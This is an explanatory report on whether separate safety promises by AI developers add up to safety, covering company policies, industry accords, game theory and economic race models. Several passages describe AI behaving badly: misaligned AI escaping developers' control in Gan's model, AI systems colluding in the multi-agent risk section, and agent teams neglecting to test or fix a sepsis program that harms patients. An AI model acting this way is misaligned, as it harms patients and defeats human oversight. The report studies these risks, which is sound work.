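# Separate and Joint Safety Arrangements Among AI Developers

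## What is the difference between separate and joint safety arrangements?

Since 2023, companies that train advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models have published promises about how they will keep those models from doing great harm. A typical promise names a dangerous ability, such as helping a person with basic technical training make a biological weapon, and describes the protections the company will have in place once a model has that ability. Most of these promises are separate arrangements, which bind only the company that wrote them. Under a joint arrangement, each company's duties would depend on what the others do, or a common body would check them all. Company promises matter a lot for now. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six ways of governing AI, includes voluntary commitments because they are the mechanism actually in operation for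 the most capable systems.

If one developer promises to stop at a danger threshold while its rivals promise nothing, or promise to stop somewhere else, it is unclear whether anyone is safer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has faced this question twice. Its 2023 safety policy implied that it would pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. On 30 November 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. Neither the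 promise nor the pause required anything of Anthropic's rivals.

### Four kinds of arrangement

Separate and joint safety arrangements differ in whom they bind, who controls the text and so can rewrite it, and whether one party's duties depend on what the others do or on someone who monitors them all.

A *separate commitment* is a safety promise that one developer writes for itself and that binds only that developer. Developers make *parallel commitments* when several of them accept the same text but each answers only for itself. In a *joint arrangement*, the developers' duties depend on one another, or someone monitors or enforces those duties for the whole group. A joint arrangement is *comprehensive* if it binds every developer at or near the frontier of the technology. An industry with only separate and parallel commitments has *fragmented* arrangements.

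| Example | Whom it binds | Whose text | Do duties depend on others? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | One company | The company's own | In a few cases, as the company itself judges | Separate |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Sixteen organisations at first | A common template; each writes its own policy under it | No | Parallel template, separate policies |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Six companies | One shared text | No | Parallel |
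| Agreed pause after any member's failed test | Whoever joins | One shared text | Yes | Joint (proposed only) |

The authorship test matters because whoever writes a promise alone can also change it alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the eighth revision since September 2023. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that has a role in the company's governance, without needing any rival's consent. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always included a warning that the company might remove key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

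Dependence on others is harder to judge, because a company's promise can depend on what its rivals do without binding them. An appendix to Anthropic's current policy contains such promises. If the company has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research) and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lapses if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.

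These conditional commitments go further than a plain promise, but they are still separate arrangements. No competitor has agreed to anything or has to supply the evidence, and Anthropic decides for itself whether the condition holds, though it concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell.

The Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced in May 2024, leave each signatory to set its own limits. The text, which the policy archive AGORA holds as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each signatory to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish its own safety framework, a policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Two signatories could set quite different thresholds for the same danger and both keep their word. Anthropic (2026) notes that California, New York and the European Union have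 begun to require frontier developers to write and publish such frameworks. Requiring every developer to have a policy does not by itself create a *common rule*, one limit that applies to every developer at the same time.

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general). They all agreed to the same wording, but each company runs its own controls and finds its own outside auditor, so for now their commitments are parallel rather than joint. The signatories have no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. They also created no penalties and named no agency to supervise compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Only their promise to meet regularly and establish standards could grow into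 a joint arrangement, and it might turn out to be the most important part of the document, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*.

An agreed pause would differ from parallel commitments because one developer's failed test would stop them all. Suppose developers A, B and C adopt the same test and only B's model fails it. Under parallel commitments B alone would stop, whereas under an agreed pause A and C would stop too. This is a much bigger commitment, but it removes the worst drawback of stopping alone, which is that competitors use the time to get ahead. Researchers have proposed such schemes, but no group of developers has put one into force.

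Joining a joint arrangement can also change what each member needs to do on its own. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most capable models protect their weights (the files that hold a trained model) against the strongest plausible attackers who are not part of any credible industry-wide safety regime. Members of such a regime would not have to guard against theft by one another. The right level of security for a company therefore depends partly on who else has joined, so the company cannot determine it through its own policy alone.

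### Which companies count as frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. In AGORA's copy of their text, the Seoul signatories defined frontier AI rather than frontier developers. They used the term for highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. This standard is relative and rises each time somebody trains a better model, so a company can fall below it or meet it without changing its safety practices.

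At the end of 2026 the term clearly fits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meta and xAI are close enough that the members of any serious arrangement would want them to join. (The White House's December list of Accord signatories, reported in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, lists xAI as SpaceX.) Those five companies and Nvidia, which matters to the field mainly as its chip supplier, signed the Accord. Several Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, also train models near the frontier, but none of them signed.

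Counting signatures is therefore a poor way to measure coverage. The original Seoul list includes IBM and Samsung Electronics, which few people would call frontier developers, but only Zhipu among the four Chinese companies just named. The Accord has gaps among American companies too. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting and did not sign. Even if the six signatories turned their text into a fully joint arrangement, it would not be comprehensive.

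### A model, a company or the whole field

Commitments also differ in what they cover. Some cover a single model, which the developer tests and holds back if it fails. Others cover a company's conduct, such as how it guards its models' weights, whether staff can report breaches safely, or which directors see the auditor's findings. A third group covers how fast the most capable models improve across the whole field.

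In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation built on five principles. Two of them, risk assessments and testing, deal mostly with models. A third, embedded evaluators, deals with the company by placing outsiders inside a developer with access like an employee's. The other two deal with speed. One is a limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems. The other is *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing or pausing capability development so that safety work can catch up. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic had already treated the speed of research separately from safeguards on particular models in an October 2026 roadmap, and planned a framework on the subject by 15 January 2027.

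Meeting the first kind of commitment does not meet the third, because even careful testing of every model does not ensure a safe pace. If a model passes a test of whether it gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon, the pass is a fact about that model at that time. If five developers each release two models in a year, all ten might pass. The next year each developer might release four, with bigger jumps in ability between them, and all twenty might pass. The test results would be equally clean in both years, but they would not measure the time lost in the second year, when researchers would have half as long to study each model before its successor arrived, and everyone who has to prepare for what the models can do would have half as long to do so.

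Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial because quick tests could no longer settle whether its models raised biological risks. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Better testing of each model would not have fixed this, because the interval between models was too short.

Measuring the pace of progress requires comparing rates over time, which can't be done by examining a single model. For example, one of the thresholds for automated research in Anthropic's current policy can be crossed if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate and the doubling is plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research. "Double" here means two years of progress in one. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9 (three times the computing power, used three times as efficiently),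 then a year at double the rate multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81. The duties that follow still fall only on Anthropic, which can monitor the field's pace but has no means of setting it.

The November pause has the same limit. It applies to general release, and a company can hold back a finished model while it trains the next one. A pause on release therefore doesn't necessarily slow research, even at the company that announces it.

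### What "effective" means

An arrangement is effective if it lowers total risk, meaning the chance that any developer's model causes a catastrophe. Compliance means that a developer keeps its own promises, which it can do perfectly in a year when total risk goes up.

A little arithmetic shows how. If developer 1 has a chance r₁ of causing a catastrophe in a given year, developer 2 a chance r₂, and so on, and if these chances are independent, then

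total risk = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ).

If five developers each carry a 2% risk (an invented figure), the total risk is about 9.6%. If one developer promises better safeguards and halves its own risk to 1%, the total falls to about 8.7%, a small but real gain. But if the other four hurry to exploit its caution and their risk rises to 2.5% each, the total becomes about 10.5%, higher than at the start, even though the careful developer kept its promise. If they copy its safeguards instead, the total drops to about 4.9%. In this example, the rivals' reaction matters more than the original promise. Real risks are not independent, since developers share methods and thieves can steal a model's weights, but this only makes the companies more dependent on each other's safety.

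Amodei argues that a careful company leads its rivals to imitate it and raise their standards by publishing its methods and winning over recruits. He measures success by whether overall risk is lower than it would have been had Anthropic never existed. An arrangement should be judged this way, against the world without it rather than a world without risk. GovAI, a research organisation, applied much the same standard in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It thought that whether the change did net good would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies reacted, and it worried that some would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

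Compliance is far easier to check than total risk. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The company specifies that the review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review can establish that the company published its reports and consulted its board. Nobody can observe total risk directly, so any figure for it rests on judgement and indirect evidence: whether a promise held once keeping it required sacrifice, whether rivals copied it or took advantage of it, and whether developers who had not made it could do the same damage.

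## Why might separate commitments fail to add up to safety?

A developer that keeps its safety promise controls only the risk it creates. Total risk can stay high because other developers create risks too, business can move to less careful rivals, each company can leave the cost of safety to the others, and AI systems that are safe alone can cause harm together.

### The danger comes from every developer

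Suppose that each of five developers has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year (an invented figure), and that these chances are independent, so that an accident at one company makes an accident at another neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. The total falls as developers cut their own risk to 1%:

| Developers at 1% (the rest stay at 5%) | Total risk in the year |
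|---|---|
| None | 22.6% |
| One | 19.4% |
| Two | 16.0% |
| Three | 12.4% |
| Four | 8.7% |
| All five | 4.9% |

The first careful developer cuts its own risk by four-fifths but the total by only about a seventh. Even if it closed down, the other four would still pose a combined risk of 18.5%.

Since developers share methods, however, all their models could have the same hidden flaw. In the extreme case, any flaw that defeats a careful developer's precautions would also defeat its rivals' weaker ones, so total risk equals the highest individual risk. Total risk then starts at 5% rather than 22.6%, but it stays at 5% until the last developer becomes careful. The more closely the risks are linked, the less one developer's promise reduces total risk.

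### Business can move to a less careful rival

These figures assume that each developer keeps its share of the market. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives reasons why a careful developer might lose share. Testing takes time and money, and a company may have to delay or abandon a product. A rival that releases first can win customers who later find it hard to switch, and can secure scarce hardware, data and researchers.

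If a developer's risk grows in proportion to its business, this displacement undoes part of the reduction in risk from its extra care. Suppose the one careful developer in the example loses half its business and the other four share it equally. Its own risk falls from 1% to 0.5%, each of theirs rises from 5% to about 5.6%, and the total is 21.1% instead of 19.4%, so about half the reduction is lost. If all its business moves, the total is 22.8%, slightly higher than if it had not taken extra care.

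None of the rivals in this example has become less careful, but Askell and colleagues describe how rivals could. One company cuts its spending on safety to develop faster, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others then have a reason to do the same. If they all do, they end up in roughly their original positions, but with more dangerous systems.

The argument is theoretical, and it depends on coming first being a real advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be, since companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios. Careful companies could even displace less careful ones, if Amodei is right that a careful company attracts recruits. Estimating how fast rivals would actually move requires models fitted to data about the race.

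### Each developer can leave the cost to the others

A careful developer also bears the whole cost of its care, while everyone shares the benefit. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each of the five companies 100 units, and a company must spend 5 units to cut its own risk of causing one from 5% to 1%. The first company to do so lowers total risk by a little over 3 percentage points, which is worth a little over 3 units to each company and about 16 to the five together. That company therefore gains less than the 5 units it spends. The last company to join, with the other four already careful, gains just under 4 units, which is also less than it spends. Yet if all five make the cut, each spends 5 units and gains nearly 18.

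This is a *collective action problem*, in which everyone would gain if all cooperated, but each has a reason not to. A company that benefits from the others' restraint without holding back itself is *free riding*. The sums above leave out people outside the five companies, who would suffer most of the harm and whose losses don't appear in any developer's accounts.

The economist Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act on a common interest just because they share it, contrary to what social scientists had often assumed. Even if they all agree on the goal and on how to reach it, they will act only if someone compels them or offers a separate reward to those who contribute. Early trade unions, for instance, offered their members cheap insurance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free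 Rider Problem*.

Only a handful of companies work at the AI frontier, and Olson warned that his conclusion does not fully apply to small groups. Members of a small group may well contribute something voluntarily, but they usually stop short of the level that would be best for the group, and the largest members tend to carry more than their share. Some unprompted safety work by frontier developers is therefore consistent with the theory, which predicts that they will do some, but too little.

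Free riders are also hard to punish. In an ordinary trade, someone who gets nothing in return can withhold the goods. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, contributors to a common good cannot withdraw it from free riders without harming themselves. A developer that dropped its safeguards to punish a reckless rival would make the world more dangerous for itself too.

The encyclopedia also recounts a nineteenth-century example from John Stuart Mill. All workers might be better off with a nine-hour day instead of ten, but each would gain by working the extra hour while most others stopped. Mill argued that only a law limiting everyone's hours would get them what they all wanted. The case for a common rule among AI developers has the same form.

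### When trust is enough

Whether such a rule needs enforcement depends on what each developer would gain by breaking it. In the two tables below, developers A and B each choose to be careful or to go fast. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's, and higher is better.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A goes fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

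If B is careful, A gets 3 points by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by going fast. A gets one more point by going fast in either case, and the same is true for B, so both go fast and get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Trust does not help, because a developer that is certain its rival will be careful still does better by going fast. If fines or lost business take away more than 1 point for going fast, being careful becomes the better choice whatever the rival does.

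**Assurance game**

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A goes fast** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here each developer would rather both be careful than win by going fast. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will be careful. Being careful is then worth 4p to A, and going fast is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. A does better by being careful if 4p > 2p + 1, that is, if p > 1/2. Once both developers are careful, neither gains by changing course alone, so no penalty is needed. But the same is true once both are going fast, so two developers who would prefer to be careful can stay stuck there because neither believes the other will be careful. Trust may therefore be enough to keep both careful in this game, whereas the prisoner's dilemma requires enforcement.

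The more rivals a developer has, the more it must trust each one. If being careful is worthwhile only when all four of a developer's rivals are careful too, the developer needs to see a better than even chance that all four will be. If it treats their choices as independent, it must be about 84% confident in each.

Outsiders can't easily tell which game AI developers are playing. Jared Kaplan's remark about competitors "blazing ahead" would fit either one, because in both games a company does better to go fast if it expects its rivals to. The difference shows only when rivals slow down, which no group of frontier developers has yet tried.

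### Weakest links and sums

The strategic problem developers face may also depend on the kind of danger. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that the amount of a common good is not always the sum of people's contributions. The outcome sometimes depends on the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain, and sometimes only on the largest.

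Barrett's *Why cooperate?* sorts the problems that countries share in the same way. Wiping out polio is a weakest-link problem, because every country must take part. Slowing climate change depends on countries' combined effort and can succeed without Monaco or Montenegro, as Anomaly (2009) observes in *Book Review*, which discusses Barrett's book.

AI probably presents all three kinds. Deliberate misuse is close to a weakest-link danger, since a person who wants help with a weapon will look for the model with the poorest safeguards, and four well-guarded models offer little protection if the fifth will help. Accidents are closer to a sum, as in the five-developer table, where each careful company removes its own contribution. When one company invents a safety technique and publishes it, everyone benefits from the best effort.

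In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian models two people who each choose how much effort to put into keeping a shared system running. If reliability depends on the sum of their efforts, the one with the most to gain relative to the cost does all the work. If it depends on the smaller effort, any effort beyond the partner's is wasted, so each matches the other up to a limit, and they may match at a high level or at zero. This second case is much like the assurance game, while the first has the free riding of the prisoner's dilemma. Harrison and Hirshleifer's laboratory experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) gave strong support to the prediction that people free ride least when the outcome depends on the smallest effort and most when it depends only on the largest.

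Separate commitments achieve least against weakest-link dangers. A joint arrangement should be easiest to keep for these dangers, because a developer gains little by doing less than the others. Against additive dangers, one developer's commitment does some good on its own, but developers are also strongly tempted to leave the work to others, so a joint arrangement would need more enforcement.

A developer that moves first can still help with a weakest-link danger. In Varian's model, if one person acts before the other, the pair reaches the highest level of effort both are willing to match, because the first knows the second will follow. Where efforts add up, going first never improves the result and can make it worse, since the first person may do nothing and leave all the work to the second. An early safety policy might therefore do more good by setting a standard for rivals to match on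 misuse than by helping to prevent accidents.

Varian's two people are not competitors, however, so neither gains when the other falls behind. In a race, each developer does gain when a rival falls behind, which could turn a weakest-link danger back into a prisoner's dilemma. The common level of safety also depends on whoever has the least to gain from safety relative to its cost. When costs differ, adding people makes a weakest-link system less reliable, which is one reason why the size of a coalition matters.

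### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell and colleagues name five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate. The first, trust, is the probability p from the assurance game. The other four correspond to payoffs in the table, so their effects are easy to calculate. In the game above, a developer did better by being careful when it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to be careful too. Any one of the last four changes below would lower that threshold to one third.

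| Factor | What it means | Change in the assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each is more confident that the other will be careful | Raises p itself |
| Shared upside | Being careful together is worth more | 4 becomes 5 |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone costs less | 0 becomes 0.5 |
| Low advantage | Going fast alone gains less | 3 becomes 2 |
| Shared downside | Going fast together is worse | 1 becomes 0.5 |

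The factors also affect one another. A company that shows its rivals what it is doing gives them reason to trust it, which makes them more likely to cooperate and its own cooperation safer. Distrust can build up in the same way. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the leaders are close together, because the advantage of going fast alone is then larger, and easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly and can respond to good or bad conduct. A sudden leap in capability would weaken this check, since a company that gained a huge lead might not have to deal with its rivals again.

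Companies also have reasons to be careful even without an agreement. Customers pay less for products they think are unsafe, accidents damage reputations, and courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes. Each of these works like the penalty that solves the prisoner's dilemma. Drug companies gain a lot from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made safety failures expensive. They add that companies consist of people, many of whom care about what their products do, so a model that assumes companies seek only profit is close to a worst case.

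This is a good reason to expect some care from a company acting alone, but it is weaker for catastrophes. Customers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, and even its developer may find this difficult. Many of the victims would be neither customers nor staff. Liability is also limited to what a company can pay. If a firm worth $100 billion risks causing $10 trillion of damage, it can be made to pay for at most 1% of the harm. Ordinary incentives therefore encourage companies to prevent frequent, visible failures more than the rare disasters that safety frameworks are supposed to prevent.

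### Safe systems that do harm together

The risks discussed so far are ones that each developer could reduce by making its own models safer. But some harms arise from the combined behavior of several models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these into three kinds: systems with the same goal may fail to coordinate, systems with different goals may come into conflict, and systems meant to compete or to check one another may collude. An attacker can also split a cyberattack into harmless-looking steps and give each step to a different model, none of which would have carried out the whole attack.

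One of their experiments shows how two sound rules can clash. They trained one driving model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to pull over to the left, following an Indian convention. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations before this training and in 31 of 40 afterwards. The experiment used versions of GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete, but the failures came from combining two conventions that are each sound however capable the driver is.

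Bargaining could produce the same problem, with higher stakes. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, imagines two AI systems dividing a territory. One makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the other firmly refuses unfair offers so that nobody can exploit it. If the two systems have different ideas of fairness, the offer fails and a war may follow, even though each system did what its developer intended. Leaving the problem to smarter systems might not help, because they would first have to agree on whose idea of fairness to use.

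Torges sees two ways for developers to prevent this. They could keep separate systems but make them compatible, for example by training them on common procedures for settling disputes. Or they could build a single joint system, which would leave no rival systems to bargain with each other. Torges thinks the joint system would be better for the world, since it would also end the race and be harder to back out of. However, its owners would have to agree on what it should aim for. Compatible systems would be easier to arrange, and the agreement would need little enforcement because nobody gains from a mismatch. Torges offers this comparison only as a first attempt, based on general reasoning about the drawbacks of each kind of agreement and a brief look for precedents. Either option requires the developers to reach some agreement, unless one is so far ahead that the others simply adapt to it.

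Two studies from 2026 measured how groups of AI agents, not companies, perform. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, on the same tasks, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both with the data provided, so the agents had to choose which goal to compromise.

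Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. In a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Teams that did well on one task therefore did not necessarily do well on the other.

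Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it once they noticed. Together these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap, although the link was much weaker for the news recommender. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to appoint one agent as safety lead, who could change any part of the program, and to give the whole team a written safety specification.

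Those agents all had the same goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came a little closer to the situation of rival companies by giving each agent a different user to serve. In its 77 scenarios, the users had to share a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result when they could message one another and 7% when they could not communicate. A single coordinator acting for everyone achieved 64%. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four members to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

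A coordinator was not always necessary, because a good common rule sometimes worked as well. In the clinic, where agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar, giving every agent the same booking instructions raised the success of Opus 5 teams from about 71% to 95%, compared with 84% with a coordinator. In the software queue, separate Opus 5 agents that all knew the order of priority did about as well as a team with a leader. But a common signal can backfire. In the traffic experiment of *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), 129 of the 240 human participants kept their average journey under 60 minutes, and none of the AI agents did.

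These results are not evidence of how companies would behave, because an operator can appoint a safety lead for a team of agents or rewrite their instructions overnight, and nobody has that power over rival developers. They do show that a developer can learn only so much by testing its own model alone, since people will use that model alongside other companies' models. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that, as far as they knew, developers ran security tests only on individual systems. They suggested that developers may need to coordinate their testing, and that commercial secrecy could make this difficult.

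## How much can one developer's restraint achieve while rivals race?

Two economic models from the autumn of 2026 give different answers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three racing developers and finds that if one of them almost stops its capability research, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If a common rule makes all three do the same, the chance falls to 6%. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers that can watch and respond to each other. In this model, both hold back without any rule or agreement when the danger is great enough.

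### A race with a shared danger

Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among making its models more capable, safety research and serving customers. The share for capability is its *research share*, which it sets once and keeps throughout. At full speed, a developer has a research share of 50%, uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and completes the takeoff period in 18 months.

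Halving the share of computing power used for research, from 50% to 25%, delays the finish only from 18 months to 22. The delay is small because computing power doubles every six months whatever the developer does, and quadrupling the amount used for research only doubles its speed.

The danger in Gan's model is misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend and escapes their control. More capable models are more dangerous to run, and training a new one adds risk because nobody yet knows its properties. Safety research reduces both dangers, and a year of it at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. In the baseline, going slower reduces risk overall because developers know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, which outweighs the longer time they spend at each dangerous level.

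Gan measures the danger as a *hazard*, the rate at which catastrophes occur. Hazard adds up over time, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H) for a total hazard of H, so a 75% chance corresponds to a total of about 1.39. When three developers move at the same speed, each contributes a third of the total, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three.

The developers also compete for a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much arriving early matters. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a developer one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three were level. The prize makes up half of the industry's total value, and the other half is stakes that the developers keep whoever wins.

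### Why a racing developer will not wait a month

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to finish a month later. Let V be the hazard that the industry would avoid if all N developers took a month longer. One developer waiting alone avoids only V/N, and it pays two costs:

- Everything it earns arrives a month later, which costs r, the monthly discount rate.
- It becomes less likely to win the prize. When all are level, this costs it κ(N − 1)π/N of its expected payoff, where π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

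Waiting is worthwhile only if V/N is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying both sides by N gives what Gan calls the racing hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle under racing is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, the developers count all of V, and nobody loses ground because everyone is delayed together. Waiting is then worthwhile whenever V is at least r, or 0.25% a month, which is one thirty-third of the racing hurdle.

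In the baseline, V is larger when developers do more research, so a lower hurdle leads them to choose a lower research share:

| | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate choices, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

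The common rule nearly halts capability research. It sets the share that would maximize the developers' joint payoff if they all adopted the same one. That payoff excludes the public's losses in a catastrophe and its benefits from faster progress.

If Gan removes the contest for the prize first, that closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each developer count the whole industry's hazard instead of its own third, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65%. The race is this fast only when developers both compete for the prize and count only their own share of the hazard.

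Gan assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into research, calculates that V is 8.3% a month at that speed, and sets κ so that the hurdle equals V. This value of κ is not a measurement of how badly real developers want to be first. But if developers do race that fast, impatience and shared hazard cannot be the whole reason, because without the contest the hurdle would be only 0.75%.

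### When one developer slows down

Gan then holds one developer to a lower research share and lets the other two choose their best response. The last column compares the resulting fall in risk with the fall when a common rule holds all three to that share.

| Restrained developer's share | Rivals' share | Risk if one slows | Risk if all slow | Part of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
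| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the benefit comes from the restrained developer's own third of the hazard. If its rivals had not reacted, the risk in the first row would be about 61% under Gan's formula. Their slowdown lowers it by only another four percentage points, because cutting research from 50% to 35% delays their arrival from 18 months to about 20.

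The restrained developer finishes after 69 months, about four years behind, and its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1%. It gains from living in a safer world, but by Gan's payoff formula its expected payoff still falls by about a fifth. If all three developers adopted the same share, each one's payoff would more than triple. But as in the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that went back to racing while the other two kept to the rule would do about 40% better still, so Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold.

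A rule that delays all three developers by one year lowers the risk to 47%, ten points lower than one developer achieves by delaying only itself for more than four years.

Rivals may even speed up. When one developer drops back, the others are more likely to win, so a catastrophe would cost them more, which is a reason to slow down. But their extra effort may also buy more, since a developer with a one in three chance gains less from a small head start than one whose chance is nearer a half. For small changes near an even race, rivals slow down only if

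Π/B > N(N − 2),

where Π is the prize and B is the stake each developer keeps regardless. With three developers the prize must be worth more than 3 times the stake, with four more than 8 times, and with five more than 15 times. Gan's baseline sits exactly at the boundary of 3, so a slight slowdown by one developer has no effect on the others, although a large one does slow them. With five developers and the same prize, a slight slowdown would give the other four a reason to go faster.

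Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about rivals' reactions. In their model, firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at most intellectual work, split limited resources between speed and safety. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three work. A safety policy that a firm can rewrite on its own may not be a convincing commitment.

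### More developers, more speed

Adding developers makes the race faster in both models. In Gan's, the racing hurdle rises from 5.0% a month with two developers to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, because each developer takes into account a smaller part of the hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from. The research share rises from 11% to 50% to the maximum of 95%, and the risk from 53% to 75% to 81%. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of developers. If each new developer instead adds its own hazard, developers may do less research as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five developers.

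Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, the firms spend more of it on speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. As Dziuda explains in the UChicago Harris summary, a firm that dropped out would still suffer the catastrophe if a rival caused it, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some AI executives warn of disaster while investing billions. It also gives them a selfish reason to support rules that bind everyone.

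### Publishing research and spending more on safety

If Gan's developers all published their capability findings immediately and completely, they would slow down as much as they do under a common rule. They would share one frontier, so nobody could get ahead and the contest would disappear. If one developer did more research, everyone would arrive earlier by the same amount and the hazard would rise for everyone. Each developer's contribution would move the shared arrival date and the industry's hazard in the same proportion, so each would face the same hurdle, r, as under the common rule.

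Real publication would fall well short of this. Developers would restore part of the contest if they delayed publication by a few months or kept any research private. Foreign rivals could read the findings too. The model's only danger is misalignment, so it leaves out people who might use published methods to do harm. The result is more useful as an explanation of what causes the race than as a policy.

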